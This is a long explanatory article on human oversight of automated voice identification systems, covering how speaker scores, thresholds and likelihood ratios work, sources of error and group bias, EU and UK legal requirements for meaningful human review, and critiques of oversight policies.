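# Human oversight of automated voice identification: what it requires and whether it catches errors

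## How a voice identification system reaches a decision

A voice identification system is software that estimates who is speaking. Speech recognition, by contrast, turns speech into text, ideally the same text whoever is speaking. Call centres use voice identification to check callers' identities, smart speakers use it to tell members of a household apart, and forensic laboratories use it to compare a recording from a crime with a recording of a suspect. All these systems make errors, which is why official guidance asks organisations to keep a trained person involved in the decision.

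In 2017 HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, began letting callers access their accounts by voice. A new user repeated the phrase "my voice is my password" up to five times, the system stored the result, and the user spoke the phrase again on later calls. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025), written for the British Home Office, describes the consequences of errors in such a service. If the system mistakes a stranger for the account holder, the stranger can see that person's financial records. If it fails to recognise the account holder, that person cannot access their own data, but nobody's privacy is breached. The same errors are more serious in a criminal investigation, because a wrong match can help to convict an innocent person and a missed match can clear a guilty one.

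The tax service performed verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which the caller claims to be a particular person and the system compares the voice only with that person's recordings. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, starts with a recording of an unknown speaker and searches a set of stored voices for a match. A search is more likely to produce a wrong match because it makes more comparisons. If a system wrongly matches two different speakers once in 1,000 comparisons, the risk of a wrong match is 0.1% when it checks one stored voice. When it searches 1,000 stored voices, none of them the speaker's, the risk of at least one wrong match rises to 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, if the comparisons are independent.

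### From speech to a score

The process begins with enrolment, in which the system receives recordings of a known person. Some systems need a set phrase, as the tax authority's did, while others work with whatever the person says.

The software cuts each recording into short overlapping slices. One of the research models tested in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) takes a 25-millisecond slice every 10 milliseconds and measures its energy in 64 frequency bands. A neural network then turns all the measurements into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, which serves as a profile of the voice in that recording. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that produces 256 numbers, however long the recording is.

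The network learns this from recordings labeled by speaker. It is trained to identify which of the training speakers is talking, and the adjustments that improve its answers also move the embeddings of one person's recordings closer together and those of different people further apart. Hutiri and Ding's models were trained on nearly a million clips of 5,994 people, and Barahona and colleagues used a collection with 111,284 speakers. The labels don't mark which properties of the sound belong to the person, so the embedding also picks up traces of the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood.

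That is one reason Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the popular word "voiceprint" in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*. A fingerprint stays much the same for decades, but a voice changes with health, fatigue, emotion, age and who is listening, and different people's voices overlap. On their reading of the research, good test results show that a system can tell speakers apart under the test conditions, but not that each person has a unique and stable vocal pattern.

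To compare two recordings, the software compares their embeddings. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, and *s* is the score. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match when the score is above a preset threshold.

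### Moving the threshold

A voice identification system makes a false match when it declares two different speakers to be the same person, and a false non-match when it declares two recordings of one speaker to come from different people. Raising the threshold for declaring a match tends to reduce false matches but increase false non-matches. In an invented example, a developer has ten pairs of recordings and knows whether each pair comes from one speaker or two. The five pairs from one speaker score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.48. The five pairs from two speakers score 0.71, 0.52, 0.39, 0.27 and 0.12.

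| Threshold | False matches among 5 different-speaker pairs | False non-matches among 5 same-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly, because one pair of strangers (0.71) scores higher than a genuine pair (0.66). A person who saw only those two scores could not tell which pair was genuine.

At a threshold of 0.60, the false match rate and the false non-match rate are both 20%. The rate at which the two are equal is called the equal error rate. Researchers like the measure because it summarises a system's performance in one figure. Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, defend it as a compact summary of how well a system tells speakers apart, though they concede that international standards deprecate it. But few services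 would want to run at that threshold because, as Hutiri and Ding point out, most applications strongly favour keeping one of the two errors low.

A developer can make that preference explicit with a cost function:

$$C = c_{n} \, p \, F_{n} + c_{m} \, (1-p) \, F_{m}$$

*F<sub>n</sub>* and *F<sub>m</sub>* are the rates of false non-matches and false matches, *c<sub>n</sub>* and *c<sub>m</sub>* are the costs of each, and *p* is the expected share of same-speaker comparisons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run public tests of these systems since 1996, used equal costs and *p* = 0.05 in its 2019 evaluation plan. With those values, the thresholds in the table, from most lenient to strictest, have expected costs of 0.38, 0.20 and 0.02, so the strictest is best. If 95% of comparisons are same-speaker instead, as they might well be on a tax helpline, the same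 scores give expected costs of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.38, and the most lenient threshold is best. Raising the cost of a false match would favour a stricter threshold. The right threshold therefore depends on how many callers are likely to be genuine and how bad each error is, and a person has to settle both.

### Likelihood ratios and Cllr

A result that says only "match" leaves out how strong the evidence is. This matters most in forensic voice comparison, where an expert compares recordings to help a court or an investigation decide who spoke. The preferred output there is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings' properties are if the same person spoke on both than if two different people did. For example, if a score like the one observed occurs in 10% of same-speaker pairs and 0.1% of different-speaker pairs, the likelihood ratio is 100.

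If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect spoke at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, and the speaker is still probably someone else. People can easily misread a ratio of 100 as a 99% chance that the suspect spoke.

Turning scores into likelihood ratios is called calibration, and it needs a further set of recordings in which the speakers are known. If those recordings differ from the ones in the case, the ratios can mislead even when the scores rank the pairs correctly. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, measures both kinds of failure. The paper *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* gives the formula in terms of logarithms of the ratios; in terms of the ratios themselves it is

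$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{s}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_{d}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

*N<sub>s</sub>* is the number of same-speaker comparisons in the test, *N<sub>d</sub>* the number of different-speaker comparisons. Each comparison adds a penalty, which depends on the ratio and on the truth:

| Likelihood ratio given | Penalty if one person spoke | Penalty if two people spoke |
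|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/100 | 6.66 | 0.01 |

A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither conclusion. Every comparison then has a penalty of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1) = 1, so both averages are 1 and Cllr is 1. Now take a test with one same-speaker pair and one different-speaker pair. A system that gives 100 for the first and 1/100 for the second has a Cllr of 0.01. If it gives 100 for both, Cllr is half of 0.01 + 6.66, or about 3.3, which is far worse than always answering 1. If it gives 100 for the first and 2 for the second, the second answer is still wrong but less confident, and Cllr is 0.8. Compared with a ratio of 1, a correct answer can lower the penalty by at most 1, while a wrong answer can raise it without limit. After one wrong ratio of 100 for a different-speaker pair, it takes six correct ratios of 1/100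 to bring the average for those pairs back under 1.

A log likelihood ratio cost (Cllr) of 0 means a system is perfect and 1 means it provides no information, but values in between are harder to interpret. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications to find out what counts as a good Cllr.

### How accurate current systems are

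Voice identification systems make very few errors on the best-known test, the original VoxCeleb test, which consists of English speech from online videos. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on it. The test is narrow, covering only 40 celebrities whose names begin with E, and Hutiri and Ding consider it too small for a defensible evaluation.

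Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 publicly available systems on 26 test sets covering 11 kinds of difficulty, making more than nine million comparisons. The best system had an average equal error rate of 9.96% and the worst 25.67%. The researchers did not calibrate the systems or tune them to the conditions, and they tested some kinds of difficulty with only one collection of recordings. A vendor who adapts a system to one telephone line should do better. Barahona and colleagues adapted their systems for a NIST evaluation of telephone and video speech in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English, but their best single system still had an equal error rate of 6.47%. Another model they compared had a rate of 0.76% on VoxCeleb and 8.06% on the NIST material, even after further training on telephone speech.

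### What makes systems err

Short recordings are the clearest cause of errors. Across the 18 systems in the study by Shangguan and colleagues, the average equal error rate on VoxCeleb speech was 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds. On a Chinese collection it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%, so no fixed number of seconds guarantees a sound decision. Background voices also raise the error rate. In one set of meeting recordings, the average rose from 4.8% with light overlap between speakers to 17.6% with heavy overlap. Noise and echo can affect similar systems very differently. Two models of the same design but with different training data had rates of 6.5% and 23.5% on the same noisy recordings.

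A change of channel (the microphone, line or compression the speech passes through) can be even worse. In *Beyond EER*, the NIST researchers Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on the same 76 speakers at two sampling rates. At 16,000 samples per second, the equal error rates were between 2.6% and 4.8%. At 8,000, the usual rate in telephony, one system's error rate rose from 4.75% to 29.7% and another's from 4.81% to 22.1%, while the other two stayed below 8%. From the first set of results alone, a buyer would have had little reason to prefer the two more robust systems. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) likewise found that all four models they tested got worse under mismatched conditions.

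Speakers also change their own voices. For *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions* (Hughes, Wormald and colleagues, 2023), six male phoneticians read the same text in 17 ways in an echo-free room, and a forensic system compared the recordings. Imitated accents and fast speech had little effect, with the error measure Cllr staying below 0.5 when they were compared with the normal voice. Cllr rose above 1 when high-pitched or lowered-larynx speech was compared with the normal voice, and above 2 when whisper was compared with any other way of speaking. In the worst mismatches the likelihood ratios moved towards "different speakers", so a caller who whispers is more likely to be shut out than taken for someone else.

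Whispered speech also shows why calibration matters. When both recordings were whispered, the system could still separate the speakers, and imperfect separation added only 0.07 to Cllr. Calibration error added 0.91 because the calibration recordings contained no whispering. The test isolates the cause of the error, but it used six trained speakers in ideal acoustics, so it cannot be used to estimate error rates for ordinary callers.

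Emotion has a comparable effect. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average equal error rate of 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. Five of the 12 models were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart, which inflates both figures, and the researchers did not verify parts of their test conditions. The direction of the effect still matters for any service whose callers may be frightened.

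A voice identification system can produce a false match when two people sound alike. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group cites twins who fooled a voice system, and warns that unrelated people may also sound nearly identical, by chance or through practice. Someone can also deliberately cause a false match with a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

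Error rates also differ between groups of speakers. Hutiri and Ding set one threshold for everyone in a VoxCeleb test and compared each group's false-match rate with the overall rate. The ratio was 1.0 for American men, the largest group in the data, 7.9 for British women (88 speakers) and 13.0 for Indian women (only 11 speakers). British women also had fewer false non-matches than average, so the common threshold was too lenient for them. Because it wrongly rejected them less often than most, they had less cause to complain. The models date from 2020, but accent and dialect remain among the hardest conditions for the systems of Shangguan and colleagues, with an average equal error rate of 24.8%. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) also reports uneven robustness across age groups, gender and linguistic backgrounds.

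Thin coverage in the training data may explain some of the gaps in accuracy between groups, but it cannot explain all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, trained five research systems on equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latinx speakers and tested them alongside a commercial product. Average accuracy for Latinx speakers could still be 12% lower than for White speakers. Women did 3.67% better than men, the reverse of the pattern in Hutiri and Ding. The tasks were very different (Chen and colleagues used a sustained "aaah" and a search among 300 known people), and a gap measured on one task is a poor guide to the gap on another. *Fair-Gate* (2026) proposes a mechanism for gaps between the sexes. Training rewards any cue that helps to separate the training speakers, including cues tied to sex, and this shifts the scores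 of men and women differently, so the same threshold produces a different error rate for each.

### Where a person can enter

An overseer is a person assigned to watch a voice identification system, check its decisions and stop or reverse them. The overseer can act before the decision, when the system supplies a score or a likelihood ratio and a person draws the conclusion. Bonastre and colleagues give the forensic practitioner in court as an example of this semi-automated arrangement. A busy service can send a person only the scores in an uncertain range, called a referral band, and let the software decide the rest. In the invented example, a band from 0.45 to 0.75 would send four of the ten pairs to a person and leave no errors among the other six. Real systems also make mistakes with high confidence, and these fall outside the band, so they are not referred to a person.

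After the system makes a decision, an overseer can review it and replace it with their own, which is called an override. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group describes this practice in facial recognition, where people validate the matches, and wants human oversight of voice systems for the same purpose. A reviewer who sees only matches can catch false matches but won't see cases where the system wrongly rejected an account holder.

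Overseeing the system as a whole means choosing the threshold, checking that the calibration recordings resemble the real ones, tracking error rates by channel and by group of speakers, and taking the system out of service when those rates become unacceptable. If a threshold accepts impostors posing as British women eight times as often as it should, reviewers can't detect this from any single call. They can find it only by testing many calls whose speakers are known and counting the errors for each group.

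## What law and official guidance ask of the overseer

The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group wants people both to check individual decisions and to watch the system as a whole. Its briefing note makes six recommendations to the Home Office. Under Recommendation 3, organisations should give people a clear role in overseeing the entire system, with the means to intervene "easily and immediately" if they notice anything abnormal. Organisations should also be able to show that well-trained people keep a prominent role in decision-making.

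This advice is not binding. The group would prefer government regulation and offers its recommendations in the absence of any. The note does not define an abnormality, which leaves the overseer's job vague. A sudden jump in rejected callers would presumably count, but a false match usually looks like any other match, with a score above the threshold and a caller who gets through. The note specifies no minimum level of training, no time allowance for each check and no share of errors that overseers should catch. An organisation could comply by showing that trained people are present, without showing that they notice mistakes.

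The group argues for oversight by analogy with face recognition, where people validate the matches. Face recognition is more mature and still makes mistakes, so the group expects voice systems to make them too. To show that face recognition makes mistakes, it cites a comparison of algorithms by Cavazos and colleagues, which is evidence about software rather than reviewers. The group cites no test in which people reviewed a voice system's matches. A practice developed for faces may not work for voices, because a reviewer can look back and forth between two photographs but has to play two recordings one after the other and remember the first.

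The other five recommendations would reduce how much depends on the overseer. Organisations should show that their models are free of bias, either from the training data or through extensive testing. They should treat every recording that the technology might use as biometric data, and obtain informed consent. They should continuously check for fake voices, and suspend the system if they cannot detect them reliably. Unlike Recommendation 3, this gives the overseer a definite condition for taking the system out of use. An independent ethics group should assess the system's accuracy, and an independent regulator should govern its use.

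### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its main oversight duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended up to July 2026, requires providers (the companies that develop such systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

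- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

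For a voice system, this would include knowing which recording conditions make a score unreliable and how to read a likelihood ratio. The duty concerning automation bias requires only that the provider enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, and people who know about a bias can still have it.

Under *Article 26*, as reproduced on the European Commission's website, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A bank would not meet this duty if its overseer had no power to reverse a match.

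Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from their bodies or behaviour without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may come from one organisation or several, and one may be the person operating the system. Recording both verifications in the system's logs may be enough. Neither passage specifies whether the second person may see the first person's answer, which matters because a second reviewer who repeats the first one's mistakes adds little.

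The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes the second check where an error could do the most harm. Police still need authorisation from a court or a similar authority for a targeted search of recorded material for a suspect, either in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. The Act also forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of such a search.

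### Which voice systems the Act covers

The Act, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes from the class of remote biometric identification any system whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. One-to-one verification of callers therefore falls outside both the two-person rule and the rest of Article 14. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is in the class if its purpose is identification, if the people concerned are not actively involved, and if it compares their data with a reference database. To be actively involved, people have to take part, for instance by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor. Being told about the system is not enough.

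| Voice system | Remote biometric identification? | Do two people have to confirm a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Caller speaks to gain access to a bank's customer service | No | No |
| Door that opens for the voices of registered residents | No, because they chose to register and present themselves | No |
| Search of a voiceprint database for the speaker on a recording | Yes | Yes, unless the exception for police and border authorities applies |
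| Search of a broadcaster's archive for a public figure's voice | Yes | Yes |
| Dialect analysis to estimate an asylum seeker's region of origin | No, because the aim is not to identify the person | No |
| Comparison of a crime recording with one suspect's voice | Probably | Probably, with the same exception |
| Background check of callers against a list of known fraudsters' voices | Unclear | Unclear |

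The last two answers are inferences. In the forensic case, the speaker on the crime recording has not claimed to be anyone, so the exclusion for verification does not apply. The Commission also accepts that a reference database may hold only one person's data. The fraudster list is harder to classify. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph performs verification, but in the Commission's view it becomes remote identification if it also searches a criminal database. By that reasoning, a bank that secretly compares each caller with a list of fraudsters needs two people to confirm a match. Yet the Commission treats a stadium gate that searches for banned visitors as non-remote, because visitors step in front of the camera. A caller who speaks a passphrase resembles the stadium visitor, but one whose ordinary conversation the software analyses in the background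 does not.

Whether a person was actively involved is an awkward test of how much checking a match needs. On the Commission's reading, police who photograph a suspect in custody and search a database with the picture are not using remote identification, because the suspect took part in a formal procedure. The same would presumably hold for a voice sample recorded at a police station. A search with an intercepted call would be remote, so of the two voice searches only this one would come under the two-person rule. The software can make the same false match in both, with the same consequences for the person it names.

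A provider can also declare its own system exempt from the high-risk class if, for example, the system only performs a preparatory task for a later assessment. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission wants all such exemptions read narrowly.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this class. The duties will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), although a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. Detailed technical standards are also late.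 By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Act gives less protection to staff who run a verification service. The general duty to train staff in the use of AI covers them, but the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened that duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

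### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data protection law covers many of the verification systems that the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as biometrics. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to a fine of €825 million against Uber.

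Guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's voice score if a bank's staff almost always follow it.

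The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take many such decisions if they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that this abolished the old right for every decision that does not use "special category" data.

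Much of the old restriction still applies to voice identification, because biometric data used to identify someone belong to that special category. An organisation may take a significant decision from a voice match without meaningful human involvement if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and in either case there must also be a substantial public interest.

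The rules for the police and the intelligence services are looser. Police can skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. This would be true even if the person never used that opportunity.

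The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers may make regulations on this with Parliament's approval. The fullest explanation so far is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Under the guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data behind the decision. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

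The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a service uses a referral band, sending only uncertain scores to a person, the decisions outside the band remain solely automated, however carefully reviewers check the others. The service needs a legal basis for any of those automated decisions that are significant.

A failed voice check could be a significant decision if it leaves someone unable to reach their money or benefits. The ICO counts effects on access to bank accounts and essential services, and gives freezing an account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. A failed check is not significant if an adviser immediately asks security questions instead, because the caller loses only a minute or two.

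The guidance is still provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned a final version for the summer and a statutory code no earlier than 2027. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Two call-centre workers

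Suppose a bank's voice system rejects a customer who has called to stop a fraudulent payment. The worker handling the call sees a red cross on her screen, and her script requires her to end the call. She does not know the score or the reason for it, and she cannot change the result, so the software has made the decision even though a person is on the line. She would fail most of the ICO's criteria, however well the bank had trained her.

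A worker at another bank sees that the score was 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60, and that the system had only two seconds of speech over a poor mobile connection. He can ask the customer to speak for longer, switch to security questions, check recent activity on the account and reverse the rejection. If he does this before the bank turns the customer away, his involvement is meaningful in the ICO's sense.

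The worker does not have to be good at recognising voices to correct a false rejection. He has probably never heard the customer before, and he relies on other evidence. This works less well when the system accepts an impostor, because the screen shows a match, the caller has no complaint, and the worker has little reason to look further. To catch false matches, the bank would have to give him evidence that does not come from the voice system and have him check it even when the system reports a match.

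### A test for meaningful oversight

An overseer needs more than formal authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired or distracted overseer can lack that self-control despite having excellent information, and someone who wants above all to finish the shift can lack the right intentions.

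Together with the legal texts, these conditions yield a test of five questions that an organisation can ask about its own overseers:

| Condition | Question for a voice identification system | Closest official requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the overseer see the score, the quality of the recording and evidence from outside the system? | Article 14 on monitoring and interpretation; the ICO on relevant data |
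| Competence | Can this person tell right decisions from wrong ones on recordings like these? | Article 26 on competence and training |
| Time | Can they finish the check before the decision takes effect? | The ICO on the timing of involvement |
| Authority | Can they reverse the result or stop the system themselves? | Articles 14 and 26; Recommendation 3 of the briefing note |
| Motivation | Do their targets and workload leave them willing to disagree with the system? | None that is explicit |

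An overseer who lacks any one of these is unlikely to catch many errors. Motivation is the easiest to overlook, because an employer can remove it without changing anyone's formal powers. If a call centre pays a bonus for short calls and demands a written explanation for every override, its workers have good reason not to override the software even when they have the authority to do so.

Competence is the hardest condition to verify. A certificate shows that someone attended a course, but to find out whether they can judge voices, the organisation has to test them on recordings whose speakers it knows and count their mistakes. An overseer who meets all five conditions on paper may still miss errors, so checking the conditions can show that oversight is inadequate more easily than it can show that oversight works.

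### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's output and know when to override it, but research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Second, the ineffective requirement gives a false sense of security. It helps agencies justify tools they should not be using, and lets vendors and officials shift the blame for errors onto the person meant to catch them.

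The voice system whose false-match rate for British women was eight times its overall rate shows how this could happen. If an agency published that figure without mentioning any safeguard, it would face demands to withdraw the system. If it added that a trained officer reviews every match, it might be able to keep using the system, even though nobody had tested whether officers could spot the extra false matches. After a wrongful arrest, the agency could then blame the officer who confirmed the match.

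One reply to Green's objection is that the better rules combine human oversight with other safeguards. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain after a high-risk system has met the Act's other requirements, which include standards of accuracy. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group also asks for bias testing, independent assessment and suspension when a system cannot detect fake voices. This answers part of the objection, because an organisation that followed all these rules could not use a reviewer as an excuse for a bad tool. It does not help with one-to-one verification in the EU, because the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to that use.

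Others accept that overseers are unreliable and want institutions designed around that fact. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes principles borrowed from democratic government, including collective decisions, limited mandates, transparency and accountability. The two-person rule fits this approach because it does not rely on any single reviewer. Sterz and colleagues offer some support for a more optimistic view. If oversight depends on knowledge, power, self-control and intentions, then some of the failures in Green's evidence may come from badly designed jobs, which employers can change.

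People can also be useful without being better judges than the software. A customer whom the system has wrongly locked out needs someone who can listen to an explanation, accept another proof of identity and restore access. British law requires human intervention on request after a significant automated decision, but this mostly helps people who know that something has gone wrong. The victim of an impostor may not find out for weeks, and a suspect may never learn that a voice search led the police to them.

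Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. Much of the research behind Green's pessimism concerns other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, so it does not settle how well people can oversee a voice system. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to find out by testing its overseers on recordings like the ones they will judge. Neither Recommendation 3 nor Article 14 explicitly requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch.

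## How an overseer notices a fault and stops a decision

An overseer can prevent harm from a wrong voice identification at three stages. During a call, they have seconds to question the result on the screen. They may then have minutes or days to step in before the organisation acts on the result by making a payment, changing an account or arresting someone. If the fault lies in the system rather than in one decision, they can suspend the system, but first they have to notice a pattern across many calls.

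### During the call

NICE's *Voice Authentication in Agent* describes a call-centre product that shows the worker whether the caller's voice matched and whether the system's confidence is high, medium or low. The result appears after 0.5 to 3 seconds of speech, and the worker can run the check again at any time. The research systems that Shangguan and colleagues tested made far more errors with half a second of speech than with three seconds. NICE's system may do better, but a worker who sees a low-confidence result should let the caller talk for longer and check again, which delays an honest caller by a few seconds.

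A mismatch may result from the phone number a customer calls from. The NICE system looks up the stored voice by phone number, so a customer who calls from a number someone else has enrolled, such as a partner's, fails the check. A worker who knows this can ask about the phone before suspecting the caller. For other mismatches, NICE tells workers to follow their employer's guidelines.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, ran a similar service called Voice ID until 20 May 2026. AWS's *Enroll callers in Voice ID in the Contact Control Panel (CCP)* explains that the worker's screen showed "not authenticated" when the score was below the threshold and "inconclusive" usually when the caller had not spoken for long enough. The worker could ask for a new evaluation, which took another 5 to 10 seconds of speech. The screen separately showed the risk of fraud as high or low, whether or not the voice had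 matched. A match combined with a high fraud risk was one of the few signs of a false match that a worker could see during a call. But according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the service checked for synthetic or replayed speech only if the company had switched on fraud detection.

McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous detection to live calls, so checks continue after the greeting. This could expose an impostor who plays a recording to pass the first check and then speaks in their own voice. More checks also mean more chances to flag a genuine caller by mistake. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of genuine callers and the errors were independent, ten checks would flag 9.6% of them at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>).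 The real figure would be lower because errors in repeated checks of one voice on one line tend to be correlated.

The worker can also ask the caller to do something that voice-cloning software handles badly. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people doing up to 20 such tasks, including whispering, speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth and talking over music. They made cloned versions with research software and scored every recording for poor sound quality, lost words and failure to perform the task. With ordinary speech, a random fake scored worse than a random genuine recording 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the ten best tasks, the figure averaged 88.7%. A task takes about six seconds, and most participants were willing to do it.

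Hughes and colleagues found that whispering, one of these tasks, makes a false rejection more likely. A voice identification service should therefore use a whispered sentence only to check for cloning, and use normal speech to compare the voice. Callers with speech impediments may need different thresholds. Mittal and colleagues did not test commercial cloning products, and they expect future software to do some of the tasks well.

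### The referral band

With a referral band, the software accepts callers who score above an upper threshold, rejects those who score below a lower one, and leaves the uncertain scores in between to a worker. The worker should see the score, the length and quality of the recording, and some evidence from outside the system, because the voice alone was inconclusive.

The right thresholds depend on the costs of errors and of review. Let *q* be the probability that the caller is genuine, given the score and the usual share of genuine callers. If a false match costs *c<sub>m</sub>* and a false non-match *c<sub>n</sub>*, accepting the caller has an expected cost of *c<sub>m</sub>*(1 − *q*) and rejecting them has an expected cost of *c<sub>n</sub>q*. Review, at a cost of *r*, is the cheapest option when *r* is below both:

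$$\frac{r}{c_n} < q < 1 - \frac{r}{c_m}$$

Suppose a false match costs a bank £500, a false non-match £20 and a review £2. The bank should then refer every caller whose probability of being genuine is between 10% and 99.6%. Without reviewers, it should accept every caller whose probability is above about 96%. The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. Reviewers' mistakes add to the cost of a review, *r*, and once *r* reaches about £19 the bank in this example should refer no one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) builds on research of this kind and concludes that organisations still need practical guidance on setting the two thresholds.

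In *AMECxSV*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can pick out the doubtful cases. They combined the scores of six voice systems with the lengths of the recordings and whether both were in the same language, and turned the result into a probability. On 922,640 comparisons of speech from 161 people, the equal error rate was 1.85%. When the software left the least certain 20% undecided, the rate on the rest fell to 0.10%. By these figures, a reviewer who simply agreed with the software's provisional answers in the undecided cases would be wrong only roughly 9% of the time, which makes agreeing tempting.

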